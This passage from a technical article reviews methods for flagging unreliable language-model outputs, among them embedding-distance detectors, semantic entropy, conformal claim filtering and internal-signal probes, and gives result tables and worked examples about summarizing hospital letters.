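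The subtraction doesn't always help. When Ren, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned larger pretrained networks on the familiar data, the plain distance often did about as well as the relative distance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes the relative distance for relying on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over to other data, and for working less well in high dimensions. For embeddings of 1,000 numbers, for example, the covariance matrix has about half a million distinct entries to estimate.

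### How well the distance detects unfamiliar documents

These are the AUROCs for separating each unfamiliar dataset from XSum:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Entailment score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Plain distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
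| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Plain distance, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Trained classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The relative distance on outputs reached 0.958 on CNN/DailyMail, where perplexity had failed. It also takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces the embeddings while writing the summary. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off took ten times as long and reached only 0.497 on the same dataset.

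The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression trained to separate XSum embeddings from web-text embeddings. It detected unfamiliar documents slightly better than the relative distance did, but it gave other news and chats similar scores. The relative distance scored other news between BBC articles and chats, which is more useful for a service that accepts a mild shift but not a large one.

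The detector can also show which part of a document is unusual. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the detector's score changed. In a news article with embedded tweets, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it.

### Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a bad output

The clearest example comes from translation, where Ren and colleagues also trained an English-to-French model and tested it on ten sets of sentences, one held out from the training source and nine from elsewhere. Their detectors did worse than chance on legal texts, with AUROCs of 0.389 for the relative distance on inputs and 0.355 on outputs. But the model translated the legal texts better than any other set. They got 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. The legal texts also shared more of their vocabulary with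 the training data than the held-out sentences did. A service that followed the detectors would have been right to show the translations, even though the detectors misclassified which dataset the sentences came from.

Ren and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate summaries because the datasets' reference summaries differ so much in style. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 summaries per dataset from 1 to 5 for overall quality, including how informative, faithful and fluent they were. The average ratings were 3.5 for XSum, 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.3 for Reddit TIFU and 1.9 for SAMSum.

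The next table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and these ratings. A positive value means the score tends to rise with the ratings, as it should.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
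| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity predicts summary quality fairly well on BBC articles (XSum) but is almost useless on chats (SAMSum). The relative distance on outputs hardly predicts quality within XSum but works fairly well within SAMSum, perhaps because the worst outputs there look least like a BBC summary. With 100 summaries per dataset, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.07.

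The correlations in the last column, which pools all four datasets, can be misleading. The relative distance on inputs, for example, has almost no correlation with quality within three of the four datasets, but its correlation in the pooled data is 0.336. The distance mostly reflects which dataset a document came from. That helps predict quality because the datasets' average ratings range from 1.9 to 3.5, but it doesn't help in choosing between two summaries of chats.

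The pooled result therefore depends on the mix of documents. A quarter of this pool was BBC news and a quarter was chats. If 95% of the documents were BBC articles, the result would be much closer to the XSum column, where perplexity alone did slightly better than either combination.

### Combining the scores

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and distance in two ways. The simpler way converts each score to a percentile rank and adds the ranks. A summary in the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110, and a higher total means lower predicted quality. The other way is a linear regression, trained on a random tenth of the data to predict ROUGE-1. The regression achieved the best overall correlation, 0.422, but adding the ranks was nearly as good and needs no reference summaries.

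Plotting quality against abstention measures how much users benefit from withholding outputs. The evaluator withholds the share α of outputs with the worst scores, averages the quality of the rest, and repeats this for every α. Error-retention curves are similar, but they replace the doubtful outputs with correct answers instead of dropping them. Suppose four summaries have quality ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1. A score that ranks them perfectly withholds the summary rated 1 first, which leaves an average of 3.67. A score that only detects unfamiliar documents withholds the summary rated 4 first because its source is unusual, which leaves an average of 2.67.

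| Share withheld | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, perfect order | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average rating, unusual document withheld first | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The detector's first decision makes the service worse, although it was right that the document was unfamiliar.

In the real data, the combined scores gave the best average quality at almost every abstention rate. Filtering by these scores removed summaries of chats and Reddit stories first, and nearly all the news summaries remained until the system withheld more than 30% of the total. This is sensible on average, but it leaves some groups of users with almost no summaries. A hospital that filtered this way might withhold nearly every summary for its specialist clinic, including the good ones.

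The experiments used an encoder-decoder model with a known fine-tuning set. Ren and colleagues expected the method to also work on large decoder-only models such as GPT-3, but they didn't test this. A hospital using a model pretrained on the web could fit the Gaussian to its own ordinary letters if it has access to the model's embeddings.

### Sampling several answers

A different approach is to ask the model the same thing several times. If the answers disagree in meaning, at least some of them must be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that another random draw could have given a different one. The procedure is as follows:

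1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to an entailment model or a prompted language model.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ to get $P(c \mid x)$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can be used to estimate $P(c \mid x)$. Suppose we sample ten answers to the question of how long Mrs Hill spent in hospital. If all ten mean three days, the semantic entropy is 0. If five give three days, three give nine and two give four, it is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms). An ordinary entropy over word sequences would treat "three days" and "from Monday to Thursday" as different answers and wrongly indicate uncertainty.

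Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of the time on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a detector trained to predict errors from the model's internal vectors.

The trained detector got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from labelled errors, which also makes it a better choice where no labels exist. But its score may still become less accurate as inputs become more unfamiliar. For example, the grouping step relies on an entailment model, which can also make mistakes on unfamiliar text.

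Its main weakness is that it misses errors a model makes consistently. If a translation model writes "Do not drive or use machines" every time it gets a certain verse of the Koran, the entropy is zero even though the translation is wrong. The method would also miss the error if a summarizer always corrected a document's false claim. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover errors a model has learned systematically. The method can also raise false alarms when answers differ only in precision. In one case, some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, and the program treated them as different meanings.

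Summaries are harder to handle than short answers because two good summaries may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people. They left summarization to later work. In their main experiments, they also removed the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes with them. The AUROC of 0.790 therefore applies to recalled facts rather than faithfulness to a source.

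### Deleting uncertain claims

Withholding a whole summary because of one doubtful sentence is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful claims and show the rest. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any confidence score into a guarantee by calibrating it on labelled examples:

1. Collect the model's outputs for n calibration inputs, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as correct or not.
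2. Give every claim a confidence score. The best method that they tested generates five more outputs and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each calibration output, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct.
4. Sort these n cut-offs and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here α is the error rate that the user will tolerate.
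5. For each new output, delete the claims that score below this cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose nine calibration outputs have cut-offs of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the user will accept errors in 20% of outputs. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the chosen cut-off is the eighth smallest, 0.7. If a new output has claims that score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, the method removes only the claim that scores 0.6.

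The new output has an unknown cut-off of its own, the one at which all its remaining claims would be correct. If the new input is the same kind of input as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to come first, second or tenth among the ten. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in that case 0.7 is strict enough. In general,

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

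The method assumes nothing about the model or the quality of the confidence scores, though it has to delete more when the scores are bad. Its one important assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the ten inputs carries no information, as if they had all been drawn at random from one pool.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On search questions and maths problems, where GPT-4 started at around 75%, filtering raised accuracy by about 15 points. It removed a quarter of the claims from the search answers and a tenth of the steps from the maths solutions.

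If a filter removes every claim from an output, the empty output counts as correct, so the filter can meet its guarantee while giving users nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this problem in systems that give the model reference documents, and proposed reporting accuracy on the non-empty outputs separately. If filtering empties 40 of 100 outputs and 48 of the other 60 are fully correct, the usual measure gives 88% and the proposed one gives 80%. They found that filtering was of little use at high levels of factuality because so many outputs were empty or nearly empty. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also warns that a filter can meet its target but keep too few claims to be useful.

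Filtering out low-confidence claims also can't restore a fact missing from a summary, such as Mrs Hill's allergy. If the summary does mention the allergy but that claim has a low confidence score, filtering will delete it.

### When the calibration data no longer match

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a hospital calibrates the filter on its ordinary letters and gets a cut-off of 0.7, which is strict enough to remove every false claim from the summaries of 80% of them. Letters from a new specialist clinic contain unfamiliar abbreviations, and false claims about them often get high confidence scores. If 0.7 is strict enough for only half of these letters, half of the filtered summaries contain an error, though the hospital still expects 20%. Chen and colleagues report that the guarantee wasn't robust to distribution shift or to added distracting material. They conclude that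 calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

A subgroup can have the same problem without any shift, because the guarantee applies only to the average across all letters. If 10% of both the calibration letters and the new letters come from the clinic, the filter could be right for 85% of ordinary letters but only 35% of the clinic's, and still be right for 80% overall. Calibrating separately for the clinic would fix this, but it would require labelled summaries from the clinic.

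*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates written instructions into formal logic. Before translating an instruction and applying its guarantee, the system compares how unusual the instruction is with how unusual the calibration instructions are. If only two of 99 calibration instructions are at least as unusual as the new one, its p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The system refers instructions with p-values below a chosen limit δ to a person, so it refers a familiar instruction with probability at most δ.

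This bounds the false alarms, but there is no matching bound for the more dangerous mistake of letting an unfamiliar instruction through. According to the paper, no method working from a finite sample can detect every shifted input. Using the filter therefore requires assuming that the system detects the significant shifts, which is a weaker assumption than that no shift occurs. A detector can also miss a change of source that does no harm, as with the legal texts in the translation experiment.

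### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal values may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its output. In principle, a detector trained on these values can also catch errors the model makes consistently, which semantic entropy misses. But such a detector learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training examples, and much of that may be specific to those examples.

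Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by using only the internal values that a model needs to solve the task. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. A sound way to solve it is to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, goes as follows:

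1. Find where the model represents these intermediate results. The test is to copy the values from one prompt's run into another's and see whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts.
2. For an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, record the model's answer and its values at those places.
3. Copy these values into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
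4. If the runs now tend to produce the answer that the model gave to the lira prompt, predict that this answer is right.

If the answer doesn't carry over, the model probably reached it in some other way, so there is less reason to trust it. A second method, value probing, uses the distance from the internal values to the boundary between, say, "above the limit" and "below the limit".

These methods did about as well as the model's output probabilities or slightly better on familiar inputs, and clearly better than the alternatives on unfamiliar ones. Across five tasks, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is good evidence that the choice of internal signal matters on unfamiliar inputs. But the method requires a known procedure for the task, and the same procedure was still correct for the unfamiliar inputs tested. Nobody has a comparable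 procedure for summarizing a hospital letter, so it is unclear how to apply the method to summaries.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested a more general detector on a harder kind of shift. They trained a small neural network on features that describe how a model's internal vectors and attention patterns change from layer to layer, together with its token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled the answers as hallucinated or not. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, from an Arabic translation of it, and from HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six language models in the study:

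| Detector trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer across languages and domains for most models. That seems too strong for transfer into English, where the average score is under 0.6. The results also vary widely between models. With SILMA, a model optimized for Arabic, detectors trained on the English or Arabic version of TruthfulQA and tested on the other scored 0.43 and 0.44, so they tended to rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. With Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English did as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic.

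The HalluScore results are less reliable than they look. When trained and tested on HalluScore, the detector for Phi-4-mini had an F1 score of 97.77% in all six training runs. A detector that flagged every answer as hallucinated would get exactly this score if 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinated and nine were correct. With only nine correct answers, an AUROC is typically off by about 0.08. Phi-4-mini's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 when the detector was trained on Arabic TruthfulQA instead, but this apparent improvement could be partly luck. The paper's margins cover only the variation between training runs, so they don't reflect this uncertainty.

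Moving a detector between languages also required rescaling its features, because Arabic text gets systematically lower token probabilities than English. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features of the whole test set before applying the detector, which needs no labels but does need a batch of answers in the new language. A live service might not have such a batch, for example when a hospital receives its first letter in Arabic.
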